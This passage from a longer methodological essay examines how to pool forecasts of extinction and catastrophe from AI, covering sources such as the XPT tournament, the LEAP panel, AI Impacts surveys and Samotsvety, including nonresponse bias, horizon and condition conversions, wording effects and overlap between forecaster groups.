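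Some decisions seem to need only a rough idea of the level of risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position. But he agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, partly because the stakes are so high. He notes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This argument still assumes that the risk is at least 0.1%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% meets that condition, but mathematicians would have to remove more than a quarter of the whole risk.

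The point about implicit numbers applies most strongly to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers objected that, given the uncertainty, the policies should also have to help if the risk is high. A government that adopts only measures worth having at negligible risk will make the same choices as one that believes the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That principle is defensible, but it doesn't follow from the weakness of the estimates.

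Publishing a number may not improve decisions, because a probability of extinction does not tell a government which danger to prepare for. Tim Harford, an economist and columnist, asked in the Financial Times in September 2026 whether exchanging such estimates is a way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them. He describes a mainframe computer company whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to what kind of machine would supply it. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and game consoles.

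### Keeping one's own estimate

A person can also want an aggregate and reject every one available. In 2025 a blogger who normally adopts whatever figure Metaculus or Manifold shows went through the estimates of existential risk, hoping to find one to adopt. The XPT was the most rigorous attempt, but after months of argument its superforecasters and AI experts still gave estimates that differed by roughly a factor of ten. Because the two groups had not persuaded each other, the blogger felt little pressure to defer to either.

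Forecasts on Metaculus seemed to contradict each other. The site's most active question on the subject gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction by 2100, while a series of other questions implied a 12.16% chance that more than 95% of people would die. Both can be right only if about one in forty such collapses kills everyone. A second Metaculus aggregate put the chance of a collapse at 3.66%, still twelve times the figure for extinction. One forecaster claimed that a single comment had arguably shifted the community's estimate by about 10%. The blogger trusted the researcher survey no more than Metaculus, because small changes in wording had produced very different answers. The blogger kept a personal estimate of 50% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, but admitted it was poorly thought out.

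Most of these complaints also apply to the 50%, which has no reference class, has no record of accuracy at this range, and comes from one person. Preferring it makes sense for someone with evidence or arguments that the other forecasters lacked, and the blogger did suspect that people with very low estimates don't understand how hard it is to align AI with human aims. But ignoring the others completely also assumes that they know nothing the blogger doesn't. Anyone less sure of that could give the XPT AI experts' 3% equal weight, which would lower the 50% to 26.5% with the arithmetic mean or 15% with the log-odds pool.

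The conflicting Metaculus figures are a better reason for distrust. If one platform's forecasts on two questions are consistent only under an odd assumption, a reader can doubt the platform without having any opinion about AI.

### Showing the whole spread

In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal believes the estimates are too uncertain to be informative and more likely to confuse people than help them. In an earlier comparison of groups, from 2026, titotal plotted the XPT's individual answers on a logarithmic scale and declined to name a central value. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest answer on AI extinction by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. The AI experts' answers for 2030 ranged from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

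The two groups' medians were much closer together than the individual forecasts within each group, but the ratio between the medians was larger for earlier dates. The AI experts' median was 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, about 36 times for 2050 and 200 times for 2030, so comparing only the 2100 figures makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

Some of titotal's explanations suggest that asking more people would not narrow the spread. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it must be between about ten thousand and a billion, which limits the error, but a very small probability has no such floor. Estimates built from several steps also accumulate errors. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Trump won, and Silver had probably underestimated how much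 success at one stage raises the chance of success at the next. Froolow's simulation left out the same kind of link.

Better data might not help much either. Researchers have recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the frequency of attacks falls in a regular pattern as the death toll rises. titotal extended this trend to the whole human population and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. The recorded death tolls span about three powers of ten, and the extension spans another seven. If the trend curved very slightly downwards, the probability could be a thousand or more times lower.

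Still, counting powers of ten exaggerates the disagreement that matters for decisions. A forecaster who says one in a million and another who says one in a trillion differ by a factor of a million, but both would reject the $1,000 policy described above. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less, so their estimates were within one percentage point of each other. The more important disagreement is between people near zero and people above 10%, and on a logarithmic chart that gap takes up no more space than the one between one in a million and one in ten thousand.

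### The people who do not answer

A range of published estimates includes only the people who gave a number. The blogger titotal noted in a comparison that people who believe in the danger seem more willing to estimate it, and knew of no survey of sceptics. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, has refused to give a figure but considers extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI methods, has only called extinction by AI "pretty unlikely". If sceptics refuse to give a number more often than others, an average of the published numbers overstates how worried the field is.

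Self-selection probably affected the AI Impacts survey to some degree. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 round and declined to take part because he thought many of them took the danger for granted. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The team's vague invitations and $50 reward could reduce self-selection among people deciding whether to open the survey, but not among those who, like Dietterich, read the questions first. Others decline for reasons unrelated to AI, such as Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who doesn't answer requests for extra work from strangers.

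Missing sceptics could change an average a lot. A quarter of the answers in the December 2024 round were at or below 1%. If a third of the field are sceptics who never answer but would have said less than 1%, and everyone else resembles the respondents, the median for the whole field is 1% instead of 10%. The mean falls much less, from about 18% to about 12%. Nobody knows whether the missing share is close to a third, and some firm sceptics do take part, since the XPT received answers of 0%.

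People who give no estimate don't necessarily think the risk is low. In Svenska Dagbladet's November 2026 survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, those who thought too little is known for an estimate were a different group from those who thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, according to Omni. Anyone averaging the answers has no good way to include the people who gave no estimate. Counting them as 0% or 50% would misrepresent them, and leaving them out assumes that their views would have been distributed like everyone else's. If 10 of the 50 had declined, for example, the median of all 50 could lie anywhere between the 15th and the 26th of the 40 numbers given. Publishing that interval, along with the number who declined, would at least show how much the missing answers could change the median.

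Experts in other fields have asked for the same distinction. Participants in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, wanted a box for "I don't know", which they considered very different from "very low confidence".

Pressing people who decline to give a number could make the combined figure less accurate. titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, trying to be humble, puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%, so the friend's figure is about 700 times too high. A survey that required everyone to answer might collect many figures like this.

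It would be better to ask experts for bounds on a probability than for a single value. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* allows this. LeCun's comparison with asteroids is such a bound. If the median is 10%, an answer of "below 1%" falls below it whatever the exact value, but an arithmetic mean or a log-odds pool needs an exact figure.

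### What goes into a range

When experts disagree widely, some specialists in decision analysis recommend keeping their judgments apart. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold for River Rehabilitation* suggests that large differences may reflect different schools of thought, in which case analysts should work out the consequences of each view separately. The AI estimates seem to be divided in this way. The middle half of the answers at the Summit on Existential Security started at 14%, while three quarters of the XPT superforecasters gave 1% or less, so the middle halves of the two groups do not overlap.

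But a range needs a rule too. A range of unconditional central estimates of extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 runs from the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 3%. If it also includes disempowerment and causes other than AI, the Summit's median extends it to 25%. A range of individual answers would run from zero to almost 100%. Adding sources can widen a range from lowest to highest but never narrow it, and one eccentric poll can move an end. Using the middle half of the answers avoids this, but then the range, like an average, depends on how many people of each kind took part.

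Whether a range is enough depends on the decision. The $1,000 policy was worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, so it is worthwhile at every estimate in the range, from 0.38% to 25%. If the same policy cost $10,000 per person, it would be worthwhile only at a risk above 1%, and some of the estimates are below that. A government would then have to weight the estimates by how much it trusts each one.

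## Do the sources ask the same question?

The estimates must be of the same thing before anyone can weight them. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% is for extinction, while Samotsvety's 25% is for an AI takeover that might kill nobody, so one person could consistently hold both views. There are simple rules for converting one kind of estimate into another, and they can be tested against the answers from sources that asked about several events or dates.

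### From catastrophe to extinction

XPT participants estimated the chances of both extinction and catastrophe, with catastrophe meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with its organisers, reports that the AI experts' medians for 2100 were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, a ratio of 4. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, a ratio of 5.6. The obvious way to turn another source's catastrophe estimate into an extinction estimate is to divide it by one of these ratios. The LEAP experts' estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, if AI progress is rapid, would become 2.5% or 1.8%.

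The rule does badly on sources that published both a catastrophe figure and an extinction figure. Hadshar lists Metaculus forecasts of 3.99% for an AI catastrophe and 1.9% for extinction. Dividing 3.99% by the XPT ratios gives 1.0% or 0.7%, so the published extinction forecast is about two to three times higher than the rule's estimate. In the small 2008 survey that Aird complained about, respondents gave 5% both to superintelligent AI killing a billion people and to it killing everyone, but the rule gives about 1% for extinction.

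Even within the XPT, the ratio of AI catastrophe risk to AI extinction risk varies. The superforecasters' ratio is 100 for 2030, 24 for 2050 and 5.6 for 2100, and the AI experts' is 17.5, 4.5 and 4. Among the 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, the ratio for 2100 is 21. The ratio also depends heavily on the cause. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 54 times as likely as extinction from nuclear war.

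The ratio is near 1 for someone who expects a hostile AI to kill everyone, and much higher for someone who expects survivors. Participants disagreed about this in their written arguments. Some pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. Others thought that an AI could use bioweapons or invent new weapons, and would need to succeed only once. Applying the XPT ratio to another source's estimate therefore replaces that source's view of whether anyone would survive with the view of the XPT participants.

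Individual answers would give a better ratio. The ratio of two medians can differ from a typical forecaster's ratio, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. To estimate how much of all catastrophic risk LEAP experts attribute to AI, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the share for each respondent and then took the median. Anyone could do the same for extinction and catastrophe with the XPT's individual forecasts, but the result would still describe only XPT participants.

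The sources also define "catastrophe" differently. In June 2026, MIT researchers published a study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the panel thought 18 of them were more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. LEAP experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. But the top level of harm in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* begins at one million deaths, while LEAP's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is about 800 million people. The MIT panel's definition also included losses above $100 billion and severe damage to democracy or privacy.

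The LEAP panel's answers show how much the threshold matters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median for the death of a tenth of humanity by the same date was 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. The MIT and XPT reports use the same word, but that alone does not justify pooling their figures.

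Disempowerment is harder to convert than catastrophe, because no published source seems to have asked the same people about extinction alone and about extinction or disempowerment together. AI Impacts combined both outcomes in one question, so a respondent who answered 10% might have meant 9% extinction and 1% disempowerment, or the reverse. A consistent respondent can't rate extinction as more likely than "extinction or disempowerment", so the 2024 survey gives only an upper limit of 10% for the median on extinction alone.

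The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up to the XPT came closest to asking about both. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes discussions in April and May 2023 between 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The main question was about existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including declines in population and very low reported well-being. But an AI could take permanent control of a large and prosperous society without meeting any of these conditions.

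One reader who considers AI takeover a serious danger guessed that the definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes he had in mind, because he saw no reason for the economy or population to fall as far as the definition required. If he were right, Samotsvety's 25% for takeover would correspond to about 6% for extinction or collapse. No survey has tested his guess.

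### Moving the deadline

A constant yearly risk, the simplest assumption for changing an estimate's horizon, leads to a short formula. If the probability of the event within T1 years is p, the probability of avoiding it for T1 years is 1 − p. With a constant yearly risk, the probability of avoiding it for T2 years is that number raised to the power T2/T1, so the probability q of the event within T2 years is:

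q = 1 − (1 − p)^(T2/T1)

For example, the XPT's AI experts gave 1.1% for extinction by 2050, 28 years after the tournament. The year 2100 was 78 years away, so the formula gives 1 − 0.989^(78/28), or 3.0%, which matches the 3% they gave for 2100.

The table repeats this test for every set of forecasts that includes 2030, 2050 and 2100. It counts whole years from 2022 for the XPT and from 2026 for LEAP.

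| Forecast | 2100 figure predicted from 2030 | 2100 figure predicted from 2050 | Actual 2100 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, extinction | 0.001% | 0.08% | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts, extinction | 0.19% | 3.0% | 3% |
| XPT superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.10% | 2.0% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, catastrophe | 3.4% | 13.3% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, catastrophe, slow progress | 1.5% | 3.1% | 2% |
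| LEAP experts, catastrophe, rapid progress | 17.0% | 14.6% | 10% |

The formula estimates the XPT's 2100 forecasts well from its 2050 forecasts for every row except the superforecasters' extinction forecast. It fails for every row when it starts from the 2030 forecasts. It turns the AI experts' 0.02% by 2030 into 0.19% by 2100, a fifteenth of their actual forecast, and the superforecasters' 0.0001% into a figure almost 400 times too low.

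The XPT failures all occur because most participants in 2022 thought that AI capable of killing everyone was a long way off, so they expected almost no risk before 2030 and much more later. The LEAP experts in the rapid scenario assumed that AI would match the best humans by 2030. Their answers imply a yearly risk that falls over time, from about 0.25% until 2030 to 0.2% until 2050 and 0.1% for the rest of the century, so the formula overshoots for them. The formula's error depends on when the forecasters expect dangerous AI to arrive, which they may not have published.

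Converting an estimate to a much earlier end date is unreliable because the result depends on how the risk is spread over time. The nine forecasters from 2023 gave 30.5% by 2200, which implies 14.6% by 2100 if the yearly risk is constant. But after the XPT, the organisers asked participants how likely human extinction would be by 2100 and by 2200 if human-level AI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters answered 1% and 3%, which puts a third of the risk before 2100. The AI experts answered 6% and 7%, which puts six sevenths of it before 2100. Applying these two patterns to the 30.5% gives 10% and 26% by 2100, and there is no way to tell which pattern suits the nine forecasters better.

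Converting an estimate to a different end date adds less error when the two dates are close. One version of AI Impacts' 2023 question covered the next 100 years, to 2123. If the yearly risk is constant, converting the answers to 2100 lowers the median from 5% to 3.9% and the mean from 14.4% to 11.3%. The general version had no time limit, and its mean was only 1.8 points higher than that of the 100-year version, so respondents seem to have thought that most of the danger lies within a century. The 100-year version is the better starting point for a 2100 figure.

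### Removing a condition

A conditional estimate becomes an unconditional one if someone multiplies it by the probability of the condition, then adds the risk in cases where the condition fails. Samotsvety's 38% for an existential catastrophe assumes that AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is developed by 2070. By AGI the question meant, roughly, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as much as that would. The team didn't publish a probability of AGI by 2070, but it did give 32% for the next 20 years, until 2042, and 73% for the period until 2100. The figure for 2070 must lie between these, so the part of the risk that comes from AGI developed by 2070 is between 12% and 28%:

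0.38 × 0.32 = 0.12

0.38 × 0.73 = 0.28

If the yearly chance of AGI is constant between 2042 and 2100, the probability of AGI by 2070 is about 56%, and multiplying this by the 38% gives about 21%. The risk from AGI that first arrives after 2070 would add to this figure. The 38% sets a deadline for AGI but not for the catastrophe, so some of the risk may come after 2100.

Multiplying two group figures can also understate the overall risk when the same people give high answers to both questions. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of AGI at 90% and the risk if it arrives at 60%, while another puts them at 20% and 10%. Their overall risks are 54% and 2%, which average 28%. Multiplying the average chance of AGI, 55%, by the average risk, 35%, gives only 19%. Samotsvety could have avoided this by multiplying each forecaster's two answers and then pooling the results.

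A survey can supply the missing probability of AGI, but the figure depends on how the survey defines AGI. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The estimated date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. In the 2024 survey, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio. The probability by 2070 is therefore above one half on the first definition and below one half on the second, although the two seem to describe nearly the same achievement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that framing can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

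Samotsvety's better-known 25% estimate has a different condition, that no other catastrophe happens before AI can plan and act with strategic awareness. This excludes only futures in which, say, a nuclear war or a pandemic comes first and prevents such AI, and doesn't assume that anyone builds it. Multiplying the 25% by the 73% chance of AGI would therefore count the possibility of no AGI twice.

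Removing this condition requires the probability of an earlier catastrophe, and the correction is probably small. The XPT superforecasters put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9.05%, about 7 points above their figure for AI. Even if all these other catastrophes came early enough to prevent an AI takeover, the 25% would fall only to about 23%. The condition matters more when adding risks from different causes. For example, if the chance of an earlier disaster is 20%, the total is 20% plus 25% of the remaining 80%, or 40%, not 45%.

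The survey after the XPT and Samotsvety's forecast both assumed AGI by 2070 and defined AGI in almost the same words, so the two groups can be compared on nearly the same condition. The superforecasters' median for extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, against Samotsvety's 38% for existential catastrophe. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive therefore can't explain most of the gap. It comes mainly from the difference between the two events and a real disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be.

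Hadshar notes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate, from 0.225% to 1%, when they assumed AGI by 2070. The AI experts tripled theirs, from 2% to 6%. But the follow-up question asked about "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause, and the superforecasters' tournament median for extinction from all causes was also 1%. Assuming AGI therefore changed their view a lot if they took the question to mean extinction by AI, as Hadshar does, but barely changed it if they took the question literally. Whether a pool can use the factor of four to adjust other sources depends on which reading is right.

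LEAP's catastrophe estimates are conditional on how fast AI progresses, so calculating an overall risk requires the probability of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts in an earlier wave gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. The ninth wave's summary has no catastrophe estimate for moderate progress, but it presumably lies between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress. Weighting the estimates by the scenario probabilities gives an overall risk by 2100 of between 3.8% and 7.8%.

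The weights are doubtful, though, because they are forecasts of a vote. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of the world. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after readers objected that it had presented these answers as probabilities. Without usable weights, the safest statement is that the LEAP experts' overall figure probably lies between 2% and 10%.

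Even in this range, two estimates can be compared without converting events or dates. In 2022 the XPT's AI experts gave 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, with no assumption about progress. In 2026 the median LEAP expert gave 10% for the same event, even assuming rapid progress. The newer panel is clearly less worried, but the two panels have different members, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried.

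### Wording and format

Two questions can match in event, horizon and condition and still get different answers. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different wordings. The median answer was 5% for disasters caused by AI advances and 10% for disasters caused by human inability to control AI, and the mean was also higher for the second wording. The second wording is narrower, since every disaster caused by inability to control AI is also caused by AI advances, so it should have received lower answers.

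Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, and the narrower version also had the higher median and mean in 2022. Mentioning a specific failure probably makes a disaster easier to imagine, a well-known effect in studies of judgment. But the doubled median exaggerates the difference. In the peer-reviewed paper, Grace and colleagues report that 47% of respondents gave 10% or more on the general version and 51% did on the narrower one.

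There is a larger discrepancy between these questions and the one about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task. That question told respondents to assume that such machines will exist, which should make a disaster caused by AI more likely. Yet its mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, little more than half the 16.2% on the general extinction question. People may assign a lower probability to disaster when they also have to assign probabilities to four other outcomes, or some may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. AI Impacts did not test these explanations.

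The best way to correct for wording effects is to average over the wordings, since nobody knows which one brings out people's real beliefs. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% across the three extinction questions in the 2024 survey. The same calculation for 2023, weighted by the number of respondents, gives 16.6%. Comparing these means is safer than comparing the medians, though it can't remove a bias that all three wordings share.

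The organisers of the XPT found a much larger effect in a separate experiment with members of the public. The median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered in percentages, and 1 in 30 million among people who answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues describe the experiment differently, as one about AI risk, and put the gap at nearly six orders of magnitude, but in both accounts the gap is a factor of around a million. Because the second group had both the odds format and the examples, it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

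AI researchers' answers would probably change less, though nobody has run the experiment on them. Grace and colleagues suggest that training in quantitative subjects may protect them somewhat, and that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher answers, which makes a drop to tiny numbers unlikely. The effect on a combined figure also depends on the pooling method. In an arithmetic mean of five sources, changing one from 5% to almost nothing lowers the result by one percentage point. In a log-odds pool of the same five, a millionfold drop in one source's odds divides the pooled odds by 16.

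For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked a Harvard audience a modified version of AI Impacts' general question in March 2026. People had come to hear Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of extinction from AI, talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk, the mean answer beforehand was 50.5% and the median was in the 40–60% band, far above the researchers' answers in 2023.

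Kestin and Soares list several possible reasons for the difference. The audience was self-selected and consisted mostly of people outside AI research. More than two years had passed, during which AI had improved a great deal. Respondents chose among seven bands instead of writing a number. They also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

The added assumption makes the answer a conditional estimate, and the condition is significant, since the median LEAP expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The bands also affect the result. Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its band, so a researcher's answer of 5% would fall in the 5–20% band and count as 12.5%, and the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% would count as 2.5%. This could raise a low average,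 but it could not turn a median of 5% into one of 50%. The choice of audience probably accounts for much of the remaining difference, though the survey can't separate its effect from that of the assumption or the passage of time.

The second survey gives a clearer result because the people and the question stayed the same. After about an hour of talk, conversation and questions, the mean was 56.9% and the median had moved to the 60–80% band. Among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Whatever the cause, an estimate can depend on what respondents heard just before they gave it, and no formula for combining estimates can correct for that.

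A third set of Metaculus forecasts adds to the conflict between the 0.3% for human extinction and the implied 12.16% for a collapse that kills nearly everyone. They put the existential risk from AGI at between 9.3% and 50%, depending on when AGI arrives. Even if the lowest figure is right, an extinction risk of 0.3% means either that AGI has at most a 3% chance of arriving by 2100, or that most existential catastrophes from AGI leave survivors or happen after 2100.

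The second explanation is possible, since an existential catastrophe needn't kill everyone. But the questions also differed in format. The 0.3% came from one direct question, while the 12.16% comes from combining the answers to a series of questions. The March 2026 figure of about 3% for AI covers near-extinction as well as extinction, so it fits better with the series than with the direct question. The Metaculus figures available for a pool differ by at least a factor of ten, so anyone including one should say which question it comes from.

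### Which estimates can go into the same pool

The XPT's question, how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, is the most natural one to use for all the sources. The table lists what each source would need in order to answer it.

| Source | What needs converting | Extinction from AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | Nothing | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | Nothing | 3% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Near-extinction | At most about 3% |
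| LEAP experts | Catastrophe, and two scenarios | 0.4–2.5% with the XPT ratios |
| AI Impacts, 2024 median | Disempowerment, no horizon | At most 10% |
| Summit on Existential Security | Disempowerment, all causes | At most 25% |
| Samotsvety | Takeover, no earlier catastrophe | No conversion |

The estimates in the first three rows can be pooled with little or no adjustment. LEAP can be added only by using a ratio that failed when tested on other sources. It fits better in a pool of catastrophe estimates, where the XPT figures need no conversion and only the LEAP scenarios remain a problem. AI Impacts and the Summit provide at most an upper limit, which can't be averaged as if it were an estimate. Samotsvety's takeover figure isn't even a strict upper limit, because it leaves out extinction caused by people deliberately misusing AI.

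These last three sources can form a second pool, covering permanent loss of human control as well as extinction. They match only roughly, because the Summit's figure includes risk from other causes, which would have to be removed, and AI Impacts' figure has no deadline. Both problems are less serious than the missing ratio between disempowerment and extinction.

Estimates of extinction or near-extinction are lower than estimates that also include loss of control. Some of that gap must exist because the second group covers more outcomes, but it is impossible to tell how much, because different people answered the two kinds of question, and many of those asked about loss of control were already worried about it. The main exception is the AI Impacts survey, whose 2023 median of 5% was not far above the 3% that the XPT's AI experts gave for extinction alone.

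## Are the sources independent of one another?

Averaging four estimates halves their typical error only if the errors are independent, meaning that one estimate being too high is no reason to think the others are too. Estimates of AI risk may not be independent, because the same person may have answered in two sources, different people may have relied on the same reading, or organisers may have recruited from one community whose members tend to think alike.

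### People who answered twice

Samotsvety has named the eleven people behind its 2022 forecasts. It recruited mostly from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, with a few additions from INFER and Metaculus, and a few of its members are also superforecasters. Any of them could have taken part in the XPT, which ran in the same year, but the XPT's forecasts are anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether they did. One known link is Molly Hickman, who forecast with Samotsvety, analysed the XPT's data for the Forecasting Research Institute and later worked at Metaculus. Her roles show how small the field is, but analysing the XPT's data doesn't mean she contributed forecasts to it, so they don't show that anyone's answer is counted twice.

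The institute's 2023 follow-up to the XPT, an adversarial collaboration, certainly shares participants with it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that all 11 sceptics in the follow-up had taken part in the XPT. Their final median of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 adds little support to the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, because the organisers had only recruited sceptics who gave AI extinction less than 1% in the tournament, so a low median was almost guaranteed. The 11 concerned participants are harder to trace because the report uses aliases. Several had strong public forecasting records, so a member of Samotsvety could be among them.

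The institute's LEAP panel probably shares some superforecasters with the XPT, because few people qualify and the institute has drawn on them repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines superforecasters as people who finished in the top 2% in a year of an earlier US government tournament, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open. Any overlap doesn't affect the LEAP estimates considered so far, which come from the panel's experts.

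The panel had 339 experts in 2025, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. AI Impacts has probably invited most of the panel's AI scientists to take its surveys, because they tend to publish at the venues it covers. If a quarter of the panel are AI scientists, and a tenth of those scientists answered the 2024 survey, as researchers in general did, about eight people are in both sources.

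AI Impacts also re-invites its earlier respondents. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a similar one from 2019, and asked them the same questions again to track changes of opinion. Anyone who publishes at the survey's six venues every year would also have received invitations to both the 2023 and 2024 rounds. The acknowledgements name more than 200 of the 738 respondents from 2022 but don't link them to their answers. Someone pooling sources can avoid counting the same people more than once by using only the latest round.

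The effect of a single double answer is easy to calculate. Suppose four sources get equal weight, and each is the arithmetic mean of its respondents' answers. Someone who belongs to both Samotsvety, with 11 members, and the XPT superforecaster group, with 88, carries about 2.6% of the total:

0.25/11 + 0.25/88 = 0.02273 + 0.00284 = 0.02557

The eleven people in Samotsvety get a quarter of the total weight, so each carries 2.3% from that source alone. A second answer in another source adds only an eighth to a person's influence.

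Shared members also correlate the errors of Samotsvety and the XPT superforecasters, but only slightly. If two groups of sizes a and b share m members, and everyone's errors are otherwise independent, the correlation between the groups' averages is m/√(ab). With three shared members, this is 3/√(11 × 88), or about 0.10. If all eleven Samotsvety members had been XPT superforecasters, it would be 0.35. For LEAP and the AI Impacts survey, which share eight people, it would be about 0.01. If the sources are strongly correlated, the main cause must be something other than shared respondents.

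### The same reading

LEAP shows how shared material can mislead a whole group. The organisers asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and told everyone that the current figure was 2%. A later version of the study behind that number gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18%. A panellist who expected ninefold growth would have answered 18% from a baseline of 2%, but 37% from a baseline of 4.1%. Adding more panellists would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same 2%.

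XPT participants also received background material listing seven earlier estimates of AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. One participant thought that many people had treated Toby Ord's estimate of 10%, and a similar one from Joe Carlsmith, as the most alarmed opinion they could hold without seeming crazy. Another recalled that about an eighth of his group had put their own numbers into Carlsmith's step-by-step model. Most of Samotsvety's members also knew Carlsmith's report. A pool that contains both the XPT and Samotsvety estimates therefore counts his argument more than once.

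The XPT's background material included results from expert surveys. AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which found a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, was probably among them. If so, anyone who averages the XPT with an AI Impacts survey partly counts AI Impacts twice.

It's hard to say how much the list influenced the answers. One reader suspected that the AI experts' median of 3% reflected the repeated 5%. But the superforecasters saw the same list and gave a median of 0.38%, so the list did not determine the result. It may still have raised both groups' estimates. If it doubled everyone's answers, the experts' median would still be about eight times the superforecasters', so comparing the groups would not reveal the error.

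News can also move the estimates in every source together. During the adversarial collaboration, six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Other forecasters who followed the news at the time may have made the same adjustment.

The AI Impacts survey seems the least dependent on the literature about AI risk. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. It reports that those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. People who have thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have worked through Carlsmith's report. However, 5% is an obvious round number for a small but serious risk, so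 two groups can arrive at it without having read the same work or having much evidence.

### Recruitment from one community

Many people who work on AI extinction risk belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Among the XPT's experts across all subjects, 42% had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. Samotsvety found some of its members through social connections, and has acknowledged that this increased EA's share of the team.

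Samotsvety also published separate results for the five members who had not been highly engaged in EA before joining. Their estimate for AI takeover by 2100 was 14%, compared with 25% for the whole team. Their estimate for an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 was 23%, compared with 38%. Because Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers before pooling, each of the lower figures comes from only three people. We can't tell from these results whether EA members give higher estimates because they know the arguments better or because people who already find the arguments convincing join the movement.

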